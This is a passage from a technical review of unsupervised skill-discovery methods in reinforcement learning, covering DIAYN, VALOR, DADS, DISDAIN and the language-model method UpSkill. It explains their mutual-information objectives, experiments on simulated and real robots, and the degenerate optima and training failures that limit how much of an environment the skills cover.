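F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The algorithm therefore only has to make each individual skill random while keeping it recognizable. These two aims conflict where skills are close together, because random actions can carry the agent into states that the discriminator associates with a different skill. Eysenbach and colleagues expected this conflict to push the skills apart. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that already rewards random actions, and gave the entropy term a weight of 0.1. The prior p(z) stays uniform, which keeps H(Z) at its maximum and gives every skill an equal share of training.

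"Diversity Is All You Need" analyses a solution for two skills on an N-by-N grid, in which one skill wanders evenly over the top half and the other over the bottom half. The state always identifies the skill, so the mutual information is log 2, the maximum. At the border, each skill must avoid the move that would cross it, so its actions are less random there. The average action entropy is log 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)), which is 5 per cent below the maximum on a 10-by-10 grid. The objective therefore favours short borders, such as a doorway between two rooms. The entropy term matters because mutual information alone would be just as high if each skill stayed in a single cell of its own.

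In the first of the 2018 experiments, the agent was a point moving around a box, and its six skills spread out in different directions. In a variant, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. All the skills had to pass through the same hallway states, which earned little reward, but the agent learned to cross the hallway because the skills could separate in the room and earn more there. So scoring each state individually does not force skills to be distinct from the first step.

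Some skills solved inverted pendulum and mountain car, two standard control problems, without receiving the task reward. The largest body, the ant, had 111 numbers in its observation. It learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, though no skill walked in a straight line. The hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested how the number of skills affects performance on later tasks. They placed 25 goals evenly around a two-dimensional space and trained a higher-level policy to reach each goal by choosing among the skills. The reward rose with the number of skills. Over five random seeds, DIAYN did better than the best run of VIME, a method that trains a single policy to seek out new experience.

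An agent can also use the discriminator to imitate a demonstration that records only states. Multiplying q(z|s) over those states gives a score for each skill, and the agent runs the skill with the highest score. On the half cheetah, this reproduced standing upright, a flip and a fall onto the face, but not a handstand. The method can only choose among skills the agent has already learned, so a demonstration unlike all of them has no good match.

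### From single states to whole trajectories

Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, describe VIC and DIAYN as two cases of one objective:

E[log q(z|τ)] + β × (entropy of the actions)

Here τ is the whole trajectory. VIC with a fixed prior sets β to zero and replaces log q(z|τ) with log q(z|s_T), where s_T is the final state. DIAYN replaces log q(z|τ) with the sum of log q(z|s_t) over all steps. The order of the states doesn't change this sum, so DIAYN cannot reward an agent for visiting the same states in a different order. To encourage skills such as "move in a circle" instead of "go to X", Achiam and colleagues designed VALOR, in which a recurrent network processes the trajectory as a sequence.

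The choice determines which pairs of skills the discriminator can tell apart:

| What the two skills do | Final state (VIC) | Each state separately (DIAYN) | Whole trajectory (VALOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End in different rooms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visit different rooms, then return to the same bench | No | Yes | Yes |
| Walk complete laps of one loop in opposite directions | No | No | Yes |

VALOR's discriminator infers the skill from the changes between 11 observations spaced evenly over the run. Using so few observations makes rapid jitter of little use as a signal, and using only the changes between them means that an agent standing still conveys nothing, whatever its pose. The discriminator never receives the actions, because otherwise the agent could signal the skill through them and ignore the environment.

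The skill prior is uniform and fixed, which maximizes H(Z), as *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out. All three methods had difficulty when training started with a large number of skills. Achiam and colleagues therefore began with a few skills and added more whenever the discriminator gave the correct skill a probability of about 0.86. Each increase multiplied the number of skills by 1.5 and added one, rounding down, so 8 skills would become 13, then 20, then 31. This made training faster and more stable. In the simplest environment, a point moving on a plane, a single agent learned hundreds of skills that the discriminator could distinguish. Achiam and colleagues caution that the additional skills may only divide the same behaviours more finely.

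Achiam and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated robots, with 64 skills and three random seeds. The results were mostly similar across methods. The cheetah and ant learned skills that travelled at many speeds and in many directions, but few of the swimmer's skills travelled far. DIAYN learned faster because it receives a reward at every step, but its skills were more likely to move to some state and stop there. They also travelled less than those in the original DIAYN experiments. Achiam and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithm, since they trained all three methods with simple policy gradients instead of soft actor-critic. If they are right, some of the original DIAYN results were due to the training algorithm rather than the objective.

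More complex bodies gave mixed results. A simulated hand mastered 64 skills in under 2,000 training iterations. These included pointing, bringing the thumb and forefinger together, and some poses that would hurt a person. A humanoid with 335 numbers in its state and 35 in its actions had learned only 40 skills after 15,000 iterations, and none resembled natural crawling or walking. Achiam and colleagues argue that natural movements are a vanishingly small part of what such a body can do, and the objective doesn't reward them more than other movements.

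They also used one set of ant skills, chosen because it was particularly good, as the lower level of a policy for a maze. This policy did far better than one with a random network as its lower level, but no better than one trained from scratch. This is weaker support for pretraining than DIAYN's results on hurdles and waypoints.

### Skills in text

The same idea applies to language models, where the "trajectory" is the answer to a prompt. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, use it to make repeated attempts at a problem less alike. They put a strategy number z between 1 and N in front of the prompt and train the model so that its answer depends on the number. For a prompt x, the mutual-information reward adds up, over the tokens y_t of the answer,

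log [ p(y_t | x, z, y_<t) / ((1/N) Σ_z′ p(y_t | x, z′, y_<t)) ]

where y_<t is the text so far. A token earns a reward if it is likelier under the current strategy number than on average over all of them. No separate discriminator is necessary. The probability that a robot reaches a state depends on unknown physics, but a language model can compute the probability of any text under each strategy. By Bayes' rule, those probabilities also give the exact posterior over strategies.

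The formula's average is an upper bound on the mutual information, though Shah and colleagues treat it as an estimate. The discriminator methods give a lower bound instead. The formula weights all strategies equally at every token, whereas a correct average would, after the first token, give more weight to the strategies that the text so far makes likelier. As a result, long answers can inflate the reward. Suppose one of two strategies always writes in words and the other in symbols, and each would continue in its own style even after the other's opening. Each token then adds log 2 to the reward, so a 100-token answer receives 69 nats, while the mutual information cannot exceed 0.69. The reward is still zero if all strategies produce the same answers with the same probabilities.

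The measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Specialized strategies can raise pass@k without raising the average success rate. Two independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.5 give a pass@2 of 0.75. If one attempt instead uses a strategy that succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other uses one that succeeds with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but pass@2 rises to 0.91.

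Shah and colleagues prove bounds on this gain. They compare the increase in pass@k with the largest increase possible, and show that the fraction lies between

1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) and 1 − exp(−C₂I)

where I is the mutual information between strategy and answer, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on I. The result rests on two assumptions. The strategies taken together must produce the same distribution of answers as the original model, and a strategy that departs from that distribution must also differ in its chance of success, by an amount that η sets. The second assumption carries most of the argument. If strategies differ only in wording, mutual information can be high while pass@k stays the same. The first is hard to enforce, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Training for correctness deliberately changes the distribution, and their main experiments included no penalty for moving away from the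 original model.

In the first experiment, a small model was trained to write arithmetic expressions from three digits. When rewarded only for correctness, the model gave nearly the same answer every time, so pass@1 and pass@5 were both 0.793. With the mutual-information term and five strategies, pass@5 rose to 0.897, but pass@1 fell to 0.390. The model came to favor different arithmetic operations under different strategies.

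They then trained three open-weight language models on 2,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the change in pass@k from the untrained model.

| Model | Correctness reward only | Correctness and mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion) | +5.2% | −9.8% |

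Unlike in the arithmetic task, the gains for Qwen and Llama did not lower pass@1. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model can explain a word problem in many ways and still reach the same answer, whereas changing one token of a short expression usually makes it wrong. Training on the mutual-information reward alone, without any correct answers, also raised pass@k, by 5.2% for Qwen and 0.8% for Llama. Most of the improvement came during the roughly 250 training steps in which the mutual-information reward rose, which supports the view that the reward caused the improvement.

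The gain for Qwen is the clearest result. For Llama, the advantage over correctness training is about four of the 500 test problems. Shah and colleagues tried several training settings but reported only runs in which correctness improved and, if the run used the mutual-information term, the reward from that term rose well above zero. The reported results therefore leave out failures that someone using the method would have to expect. Shah and colleagues suspect that the R1 model did worse because it is smaller and had already undergone more optimization. Using more than five strategies brought no significant benefit. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models trained on GSM8K with the mutual-information term generally did no better than those trained without it, and the Llama model fell well below its untrained version.

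## Predicting the states from the skill

DADS, the method of Sharma and colleagues, learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill, whereas a discriminator infers the skill from a state. DADS rewards the agent for transitions that are likely under the current skill but unlikely under the others, according to the model.

### Deriving the reward

DADS maximizes the information that the skill carries about the next state, given the current one:

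I(S′;Z|S) = E[log p(s′|s,z) − log p(s′|s)]

Both probabilities are unknown. The first depends on the environment's dynamics and on the actions the policy chooses under skill z. The second averages the first over the skills that could be running in state s.

For the first, DADS trains a network q(s′|s,z), called the skill dynamics, to give high probability to the transitions the agent has recorded. The algebra is the same as for the discriminator:

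I(S′;Z|S) = E[log q(s′|s,z) − log p(s′|s)] + E[D_KL(p(·|s,z)‖q(·|s,z))]

As before, dropping the last term leaves a true lower bound.

The bound still contains p(s′|s). DADS replaces it with the model's average over L skills drawn from the prior, which gives the reward

r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / ((1/L) Σ_i q(s′|s,z_i)) ], with each z_i drawn from p(z)

Suppose an ant has four equally likely skills, one for each compass direction, and takes a step east while running the east skill. The model gives this step a probability of 0.8 under the east skill, 0.1 under north, 0.08 under south and 0.02 under west. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or 1.16 nats. The maximum is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The same step under the west skill would earn log(0.02/0.25), or −2.53 nats. If the model gave the step a probability of 0.8 under all four skills, the reward would be zero even though the step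 is predictable, because the other skills would be just as likely to produce it.

With discrete skills, DADS averages over all of them. With continuous skills, Sharma and colleagues used 500 samples in simulation.

### Why the reward is only an approximation

Replacing p(s′|s) breaks the guarantee. If m(s′|s) is the average that DADS uses instead, the expected reward is

I(S′;Z|S) − E[D_KL(p(·|s,z)‖q(·|s,z))] + E[D_KL(p(·|s)‖m(·|s))]

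Errors in the skill dynamics lower this value, but errors in the average raise it, so the result can be higher or lower than the true mutual information.

The problem would remain even with a perfect model q. The true p(s′|s) weights each skill by how likely it is to be running in s, whereas DADS weights the skills by the prior. Suppose one skill walks east from the start and another walks west. After the first step, the agent's position already identifies the skill, so the next state adds no information about it. But the model still predicts opposite steps for the two skills, so DADS gives a reward of log 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step. Long answers inflate the reward in *UpSkill* for the same reason.

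DADS therefore rewards differences in how the skills would behave if each started from the current state. Sharma and colleagues consider this reasonable for locomotion, where they want every skill to work from anywhere. Their policies generally do not receive the agent's global coordinates, so "walk west" means the same thing in places where the agent has never used that skill.

They also considered using a second network to estimate which skills are likely in each state, but the result would still not be a lower bound. They tried drawing a new skill at every step, which would make the prior the correct weighting, but learning slowed severely and produced no useful skills. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, use the same estimator and call it biased, though they found it works well in practice.

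### Planning with a new reward

The skill dynamics can predict where the agent would end up after running one skill and then another, which makes planning over skills possible. A discriminator, which recognizes a skill from its results, cannot make this prediction.

The planner keeps an estimate of the best sequence of skills. It simulates many variations of this sequence, then replaces the estimate with their weighted average. Variation k has a weight proportional to exp(10R_k), where R_k is its total simulated reward, so a variation that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight.

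When the reward measured the distance to a goal at every step, Sharma and colleagues planned only one ten-step skill ahead, using 50 samples and ten rounds. When the agent received a reward only near the goal, they planned four skills of 25 steps each, simulating 100 steps ahead, because shorter plans would usually have earned no reward and so could not have been compared.

### Results in simulation

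The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits. It did not learn the flips that DIAYN had produced, because landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and the humanoid learned to walk in different directions. VALOR's humanoid had learned nothing like natural walking, but the two methods also used different algorithms to train the policy.

On the ant, Sharma and colleagues compared 20 discrete skills with a two-dimensional continuous skill space. The continuous skills covered more directions, and the direction of travel changed smoothly with z. Repeated runs of the same skill also stayed much closer together than with DIAYN. This consistency matters for combining skills because a planner or higher-level policy has to predict roughly where each skill will leave the agent.

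The main test was to walk the ant to a given position. The comparisons were:

- **Models of individual actions.** A standard model-based method predicted the effect of each action instead of each skill. Planning over DADS skills kept the ant closer to the goal on average, even when the other method had trained on the test goal itself.
- **A learned higher-level policy.** The policy could not combine DIAYN's skills to reach the goals, but it succeeded with DADS skills. It then performed about as well as the planner, after 200,000 additional training steps per goal.
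- **A policy trained to reach goals.** This policy had practised on goals up to 10 metres away along each axis. It did about as well as the planner within that range and deteriorated suddenly beyond it, whereas the planner's performance declined gradually. When only arrival earned a reward, the policy failed, but the planner did nearly as well as before up to about 20 metres.

These results are strong for a method that trained without the task reward. But all three comparisons use one task, reaching an x–y position, and Sharma and colleagues had restricted the skill dynamics to x–y position during pretraining. Pretraining therefore used prior knowledge of which state variables the task would depend on, though not of the specific goals.

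Park and Levine tested DADS more broadly, on 13 tasks with seven simulated bodies. Their own method chooses a new z at every step and adds a reward for transitions on which several learned models disagree. Without that reward, and with z held constant, it becomes DADS. In both methods, the model's predicted returns were fairly close to the agent's actual returns. DADS nevertheless scored far lower, as the behaviours it had learned were often not enough for the tasks. Park and Levine attribute the lower scores to its limited coverage of states and actions.

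### Training on a real quadruped

The original algorithm discards its data after each round of training, which is practical in simulation but not on physical robots. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced off-DADS, which reuses older transitions.

Stored rewards go out of date whenever q changes, so off-DADS recalculates them with the latest q. The stored transitions also come from older policies, so when training q, the algorithm weights each transition by the probability of its action under the current policy divided by the probability under the old one. For example, a transition whose action has risen in probability from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a weight of 3. The algorithm keeps the weights between 1/10 and 10 to prevent a few transitions from dominating. This correction is incomplete because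 it ignores changes in which states the policy visits. In simulation, off-DADS needed as little as a quarter of the data that DADS did.

The real-world experiment used two D'Kitty robots, small four-legged machines with 12 joints each, in a walled area of 4 by 4 metres. Five cameras tracked their positions. The policy received 43 numbers describing the robot, but the skill dynamics used only its x–y position. Each skill was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward used 100 sampled skills.

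Training took 20 hours over three days, including maintenance, and produced about 300,000 steps of data. An episode ended early if the robot tilted by more than 25 degrees. In the first hour the robot learned to stay upright, which made episodes longer. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but moved in fairly random directions, and by about 16 hours it could move reliably in several directions.

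In 20 trials with randomly chosen skills, the robot travelled an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once. The planner could also combine skills to walk the robot to a marked goal. Sharma and colleagues show example paths but give no success rate.

The experiment needed no task reward, but people had to set the robots upright after falls, move them away from the walls, tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. To avoid collisions, the team removed one of the two robots about two-fifths of the way through. As the remaining robot learned to walk further, they shortened episodes from 200 steps to 60, which eventually harmed learning. Training stopped because the robot had run out of room, although its reward was still rising.

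Later work on real quadrupeds has reintroduced task rewards. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a Unitree A1 on five hours of real data and used a learned model of the robot to generate additional practice. Their method, URSA, rewards forward movement and excludes states a person has marked as unsafe. It varies the gait within those limits instead of maximizing mutual information. Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, used skill discovery to help a robot find ways over obstacles, then transferred the policy to a physical robot, which leapt across a gap.

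### How the two forms differ in practice

With exact probabilities, the reverse and forward forms give every state the same reward, as Campos and colleagues illustrate on a grid with two skills. The forms differ once an algorithm has to learn the probabilities:

| | Reverse form (DIAYN) | Forward form (DADS) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Probability of each skill, given a state | Probability of each next state, given a state and skill |
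| Remaining term | p(z), which is known | p(s′\|s), which the algorithm must estimate |
| Average information reward | Lower bound on the mutual information | Above or below the mutual information |
| Use after training | Recognizing skills | Simulating skills |

Campos and colleagues compared the two forms directly by training both on a maze, using a forward version that predicted states instead of transitions. The discriminator divided the maze into regions, one for each skill, and extended them over places the agent had never visited. A skill earned the full reward anywhere in its region, so with a bonus for random actions it could wander. This helps explain why DIAYN's skills vary more from run to run.

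The forward version modeled each skill's states with a Gaussian, so its reward depended on distance. Suppose the predicted mean step is +1 under one skill and −1 under another, each with a variance of 1. Under the first skill, the agent earns 0.57 nats for a step of +1 but 0.67 for a step of +2, because the larger step is even less likely under the second skill. The agent therefore gets more reward for going further than the predicted mean. In the maze, some skills had their highest reward in places the agent had never reached. This incentive comes from the shape of the Gaussian rather than from the mutual information, and it was too weak to get the agent out of the first room often.

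*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) credits the forward form with more varied behaviour because it explicitly maximizes the entropy of the states. The two forms are equal when computed exactly, so any such advantage must come from how an algorithm estimates that entropy. DADS estimates it using only its own skills. *CIC* (2022) instead uses distances between visited states, and Campos and colleagues fix the state distribution before learning any skills.

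A discriminator can ignore parts of an image that don't help identify the skill, but a model of the next state has to predict the whole image. Pixels that no skill affects should cancel out of the DADS reward, but they do so only if the model's predictions for them are the same under every skill. In a 64-by-64 image, a consistent error of 0.001 nats per pixel adds up to about 4 nats, which exceeds the maximum reward for 50 perfectly distinguishable skills. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that DADS does not scale to high dimensions because its reward requires an estimate of p(s′|s). Sharma and colleagues left image-based learning to future work.

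Restricting the model to x–y position avoids this difficulty, but it also determines which behaviors count as different skills. The ant gets no reward for using different gaits to follow the same path. The planner can use predicted positions to calculate the distance to a goal, but not to tell whether the robot is standing on its hind legs. DIAYN, which does not use the forward form, also needed the x–y restriction to learn competitive navigation skills for the ant. URSA can learn its own features by compressing the robot's state into two numbers, but Grillotti and colleagues report that its performance depends critically on which variables they feed into the compression. They expect that leaving out the rear-leg joints would produce less varied rear-leg movements and a robot that copes worse when a rear leg fails.

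## How the objective can be maximized without broad control

Trained skills may cover only a small part of an environment for two reasons. The skills may already maximize the mutual information, so even a perfect training algorithm would do no better. This is a degenerate optimum, and removing it takes a different objective or a different number of skills. Or training may have stopped short of the maximum, and a better algorithm could help without changing the objective.

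### Skills only need to be distinguishable

An agent starts in cell 10 of a 100-cell corridor and can step left, step right or stay. It has four equally likely skills, and the observer sees the cell where a run of 100 steps ends. If the skills end in cells 10, 11, 12 and 13, the final cell always identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Z), which is 2 bits. The mutual information is also 2 bits if the skills end in cells 10, 40, 70 and 100, so the objective does not reward the wider spread.

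In a finite, deterministic environment, an agent can maximize the mutual information without reaching every state if it has too few skills, and adding skills fixes this. In a corridor of 100 cells, an agent with 50 skills can reach its maximum of log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, with each skill ending in a different cell of the left half. With 100 skills, the maximum rises to log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent can reach it only if each skill ends in a different cell, which requires reaching all 100.

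This argument assumes that the agent moves exactly as intended and that the observer sees only the final cell. Dropping either assumption changes the comparison for four skills:

| What the observer sees | Skills end in cells 10 to 13 | Skills end 30 cells apart |
|---|---|---|
| Final cell | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Final cell, when the agent may slip | 1.31 bits | 2 bits |
| The cell at a random step of the run | 1.88 bits | 1.39 bits |

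In the middle row, the agent ends one cell too far left with probability 0.1 and one cell too far right with the same probability. Neighbouring skills now overlap, so spacing them out raises the objective. Skills three cells apart no longer overlap, so moving them further apart has no effect on it.

DIAYN's bonus for random actions has a similar effect because it adds noise to the behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues tested different weights for this bonus on a point moving in a box. With a small weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but missed large parts of the box. A larger weight made them visit more varied states, and an even larger weight made them hard to tell apart.

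The last row of the table shows the result of scoring every state, as DIAYN does. The agent walks straight to its cell and waits there. Skills with distant destinations share more of their routes, so in this case the objective is higher for the narrow set.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a two-player cooking game. It compares two policies, one of which visits a wider range of states. Both can reach the same maximum, H(Z), if the entropy of the skills is smaller than the entropy of the states. An agent could therefore make its skills recognizable through small habits of its own, without responding to its partner. The entropy condition fails in the corridor with 100 skills, where reaching the maximum requires full coverage. The paper also claims, based on earlier research into neural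 networks, that discriminators tend to pick up incidental features of the state.

### Small movements count as much as large ones

Mutual information does not depend on how far apart states are. For any invertible function f,

I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z)

Applying an invertible function f to the states doesn't change the mutual information, because it depends only on the ratio ρ(s|z)/ρ(s). If the states are discrete, f only renames them, and their probabilities stay the same. If they are continuous, f may stretch or compress the space, but this multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

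Suppose an agent's skills end at various points in a field ten metres wide. Dividing every coordinate by 100 shrinks the pattern to ten centimetres wide but leaves the mutual information unchanged. If the agent can produce both patterns equally accurately, they score the same on the objective.

Writing the objective in the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), does not make it sensitive to scale. Doubling every distance on a line adds one bit to both H(S) and H(S|Z), so the objective stays the same.

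Adding skills doesn't ensure broad control in a continuous space. A thousand skills can end at points one micrometre apart, all within a millimetre. If the agent's movements and the observer's measurements are exact, these skills yield the maximum mutual information of 9.97 bits.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, show how this happens with a learned discriminator. For continuous skills, a common choice is a Gaussian with a fixed variance of 1, centred on the network's estimate μ(s) of the skill. Up to a constant, the reward is then

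−½ ‖z − μ(s)‖²

The reward is highest when the discriminator's prediction, μ(s), equals z. Suppose z is a number between −1 and 1, and a robot sets the angle of one knee to z/100 radians. A discriminator that multiplies the angle by 100 recovers z exactly. The robot then gets the largest possible reward for a barely visible movement, and a larger movement cannot increase the reward.

Because the objective has infinitely many optima, Park and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever is easiest to reach, usually a set of static skills. In their tests on the ant, continuous versions of DIAYN and DADS learned only to hold different postures in place, unless someone restricted the state variables that defined a skill. But in the original DIAYN experiments, which used discrete skills, the ant learned to walk in curves. The objective permits static skills but does not require them, so the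 outcome depends on other details of the method.

An agent can also ignore objects it could move. In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm can push an object across a table. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* reports that DIAYN's skills moved the gripper to different places but did not move the object. The gripper's position was enough to identify the skill, so learning to push would have brought no further reward.

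Sharma and colleagues restricted the observer to x–y position, so it could not use the ant's posture to tell skills apart. In principle, the ant could still satisfy the objective by shifting a few millimetres in different directions. Later methods, including LSD by Park and colleagues and its successor METRA, change the objective to reward skills for the distance they cover.

### An optimum that can leave the environment unexplored

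The skills in the corridor are narrow, but an observer might still learn everything about how the corridor works. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment in which maximizing DIAYN's objective conflicts with learning how the environment behaves.

The agent does not know the value of a bit θ, which is either 0 or 1 and determines where one of its actions leads. From the start state it has three actions:

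- READ leads to state R₀ if θ is 0 and to state R₁ if θ is 1.
- LABEL₀ leads to state L₀, whatever θ is.
- LABEL₁ leads to state L₁, whatever θ is.

Whichever state the agent reaches, it stays there for good. Only READ reveals θ.

Suppose DIAYN trains two equally likely skills. Skill 0 takes LABEL₀ and skill 1 takes LABEL₁. The resulting state identifies the skill, so the mutual information reaches its maximum, log 2. Actions have no effect after the first step, so the agent can then choose among all three at random, which also maximizes the action entropy at log 3. The two skills are therefore optimal for any positive weight on the entropy term, but the agent never learns θ with either one.

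If both skills chose READ, they would end in the same state and the mutual information would be zero. If each chose READ with probability p and its own label otherwise, the mutual information would be 1 − p bits. At an optimum the two skills can't share any first action, so at most one of them can ever use READ as a label, and the other must use LABEL₀ or LABEL₁. An agent that picks a skill at random therefore reads θ with a probability s of at most one half.

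Viteri and colleagues measure the loss as the error in reproducing, from the record of a run, what READ would have shown. The record contains the answer if the agent read θ; otherwise the best option is to guess, which is wrong half the time. The error is therefore (1 − s)/2, where s is the probability that the agent reads θ. It lies between 1/4 and 1/2 for DIAYN's optimal skills and is zero for a policy that always reads. A longer run does not reduce the error, because the agent can never return to the start.

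The proof assumes that each skill is a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, and that the discriminator receives that state but not the actions or the earlier history. It also assumes that the objective uses the undiscounted distribution of states after the first move and is computed separately for each of the two possible values of θ, not averaged over them. The theorem covers only exact optima, and Viteri and colleagues make no claim about what DIAYN's neural networks would learn.

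The result also depends on judging a single run with one skill. An agent that tried both skills in separate runs could discover θ if one of them used READ. The objective permits this but does not reward it. With three skills, the argument from the corridor applies again. Reaching the maximum of log 3 would require a different skill to end in each of the three reachable states, so one skill would always use READ. An agent that drew a single skill at random would still discover θ only one time in three.

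Maximizing empowerment can also conflict with exploration. In another of Viteri and colleagues' environments, an agent makes one permanent choice at the start. It can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring, after which a display goes dark, or keep the display on and set its digit by pressing buttons. The agent already knows how the display works, so using it teaches the agent nothing. But controlling the digit gives one bit of empowerment at every second step, so the policy with the highest average empowerment always keeps the display on instead of finding out about the alarm.

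### Low rewards in unfamiliar states

Even when the maximum requires broad coverage, an agent may not reach it, because new states can give less reward than familiar ones. Campos and colleagues calculate the difference for N equally likely skills. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, that skill receives a reward of log N. In a state that no skill has visited, the discriminator has no data from which to infer the skill, and if it treats all skills as equally likely, the reward is zero. The forward form gives the same result, because a new state is equally improbable under every skill. If the discriminator had an extra category for "never seen", it would give each skill a probability near zero in new states, and the reward would fall without limit.

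Campos and colleagues then trained agents in two-dimensional mazes, where movement was easy to learn and poor coverage was easy to see. The agent observed its position but not the walls, and each episode lasted 50 steps. The largest maze measured 10 by 10 units and had narrow passages between its rooms. The team trained ten skills with a reverse method and a forward method, tuned each method separately, and plotted 20 runs per skill.

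Neither method took the agent beyond the area an untrained policy already reached. Most skills took it to different parts of the first room. In a simpler 5-by-5 maze, the skills did not take the agent to the right side. In a corridor 12 units long, moving the start from the centre to the left end produced completely different skills, even though the agent could still reach every place.

Campos and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to how these methods optimize the objective. The methods estimate the state distribution from the agent's own behaviour, so training strengthens whatever the initial random policy happened to do. To address this, Campos and colleagues choose the state distribution before learning any skills.

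The maze results may have another explanation. The calculation assumes that the discriminator is uncertain in new states, but in the large maze it had confidently extended its regions over places the agent had never visited, so those places could have given the full reward. Ten skills can also be distinguished within a single room, so an agent that stays there may already come close to the objective's maximum of log 10. Even with a perfect algorithm, the agent may have had little to gain by leaving.

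*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) provides a clearer case of a training failure. The agent moves around a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, starting in the top left corner. A run lasts 20 steps, long enough to reach all but one cell, and the discriminator receives only the final cell. With 128 skills available, the agent must end runs in every reachable cell to maximize the objective.

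The effective number of skills, 2 raised to the average reward in bits, measures success. Because 128 equally likely skills cannot divide evenly among 103 cells, the largest possible value is about 98. Agents trained in the usual way never exceeded 30 and barely left the first room. Having too few skills available cannot explain this result.

Strouse and colleagues argue that the discriminator can be uncertain for two reasons. Several skills may visit the same state, in which case the policy has to change, or the discriminator may have seen too few examples, in which case the agent should go back and collect more. The standard reward is low in both cases, so it discourages the agent from collecting the missing data.

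Their remedy, called DISDAIN, trains several discriminators that start from different random weights. In states with few examples, the discriminators tend to give different answers. The agent receives a bonus for this disagreement:

r = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a familiar state that both skills visit, each discriminator gives both skills a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each individual prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus is zero. In a new state, one discriminator gives skill 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The bonus is the difference, 0.53 bits. The ordinary skill reward is zero in both states because it uses the average prediction, which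 is 0.5 in each.

In the four-rooms environment, DISDAIN roughly tripled the effective number of skills, and the best runs reached about 90. These results come from the ten best of 20 runs for each method. Training several discriminators without the bonus helped only slightly. A simpler bonus, based on how often episodes had ended in each cell, worked about as well as DISDAIN. The experiment supports the claim that new states earned too little reward, but it doesn't show that the bonus has to come from disagreement between discriminators.

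Counting visits is impractical when observations are images, so Strouse and colleagues also tested DISDAIN on 57 Atari games, with 64 skills and three runs per game. They compared it with random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for images that a network cannot yet predict well. The table shows the number of games on which each method improved over ordinary skill learning.

| Method | Any increase in skills | More than 5 extra skills | More than 10 extra skills |
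|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Several discriminators, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |

DISDAIN helped in most games, but in 34 of the 52 the gain was no more than five skills. RND harmed learning once its bonus became about as large as the skill reward. Strouse and colleagues suggest that RND suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the reward in skill learning keeps changing.

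*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out a limitation of DISDAIN's novelty bonus. Once some skills have visited an area often enough, the discriminators agree there and the bonus disappears for the other skills too. If every skill has stayed in one corner of a maze, none receives a bonus for moving around in that corner, even if the way out lies through it.

The bonus fades as the discriminators learn, so it helps with training failures but does not remove the degenerate optima. In the 100-cell corridor, an agent with four skills could explore every cell while the bonus lasted, then settle in four adjacent cells and still achieve the full 2 bits of mutual information.

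### Learned priors that collapse

Training can also fail by concentrating on a few skills and neglecting the rest. This happens when the algorithm learns the skill prior p(z), as VIC does, instead of keeping it uniform. To study the effect, Eysenbach and colleagues added a learned prior to their own method. The update that maximizes the objective for the current skills is

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z))

where ℓ(z) is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to skill z while that skill is running. If ℓ is −0.1 for one skill and −2.3 for another, the agent will run the first about nine times as often. The second then gets little practice, so it has little chance to become more distinctive. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the "Matthew Effect", after the observation that those who have much tend to receive more. The update causes trouble because it judges skills before they have had time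 to develop.

Eysenbach and colleagues started with 50 skills on the half cheetah, the inverted pendulum and mountain car, with three random seeds for each. They measured the effective number of skills as exp(H(Z)), which is 50 for a uniform prior. With a learned prior, it fell by about a factor of ten. Since the mutual information cannot exceed H(Z), this lowers its upper bound from 3.9 nats to about 1.6. If the environment allows 50 distinguishable skills, the collapse is a training failure rather than an optimum.

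Keeping the prior uniform prevents the collapse, though it can slightly reduce mutual information when the best skills should not be equally frequent. The comparison changed only the prior, so it isolates the prior's effect well but does not test the original VIC algorithm.

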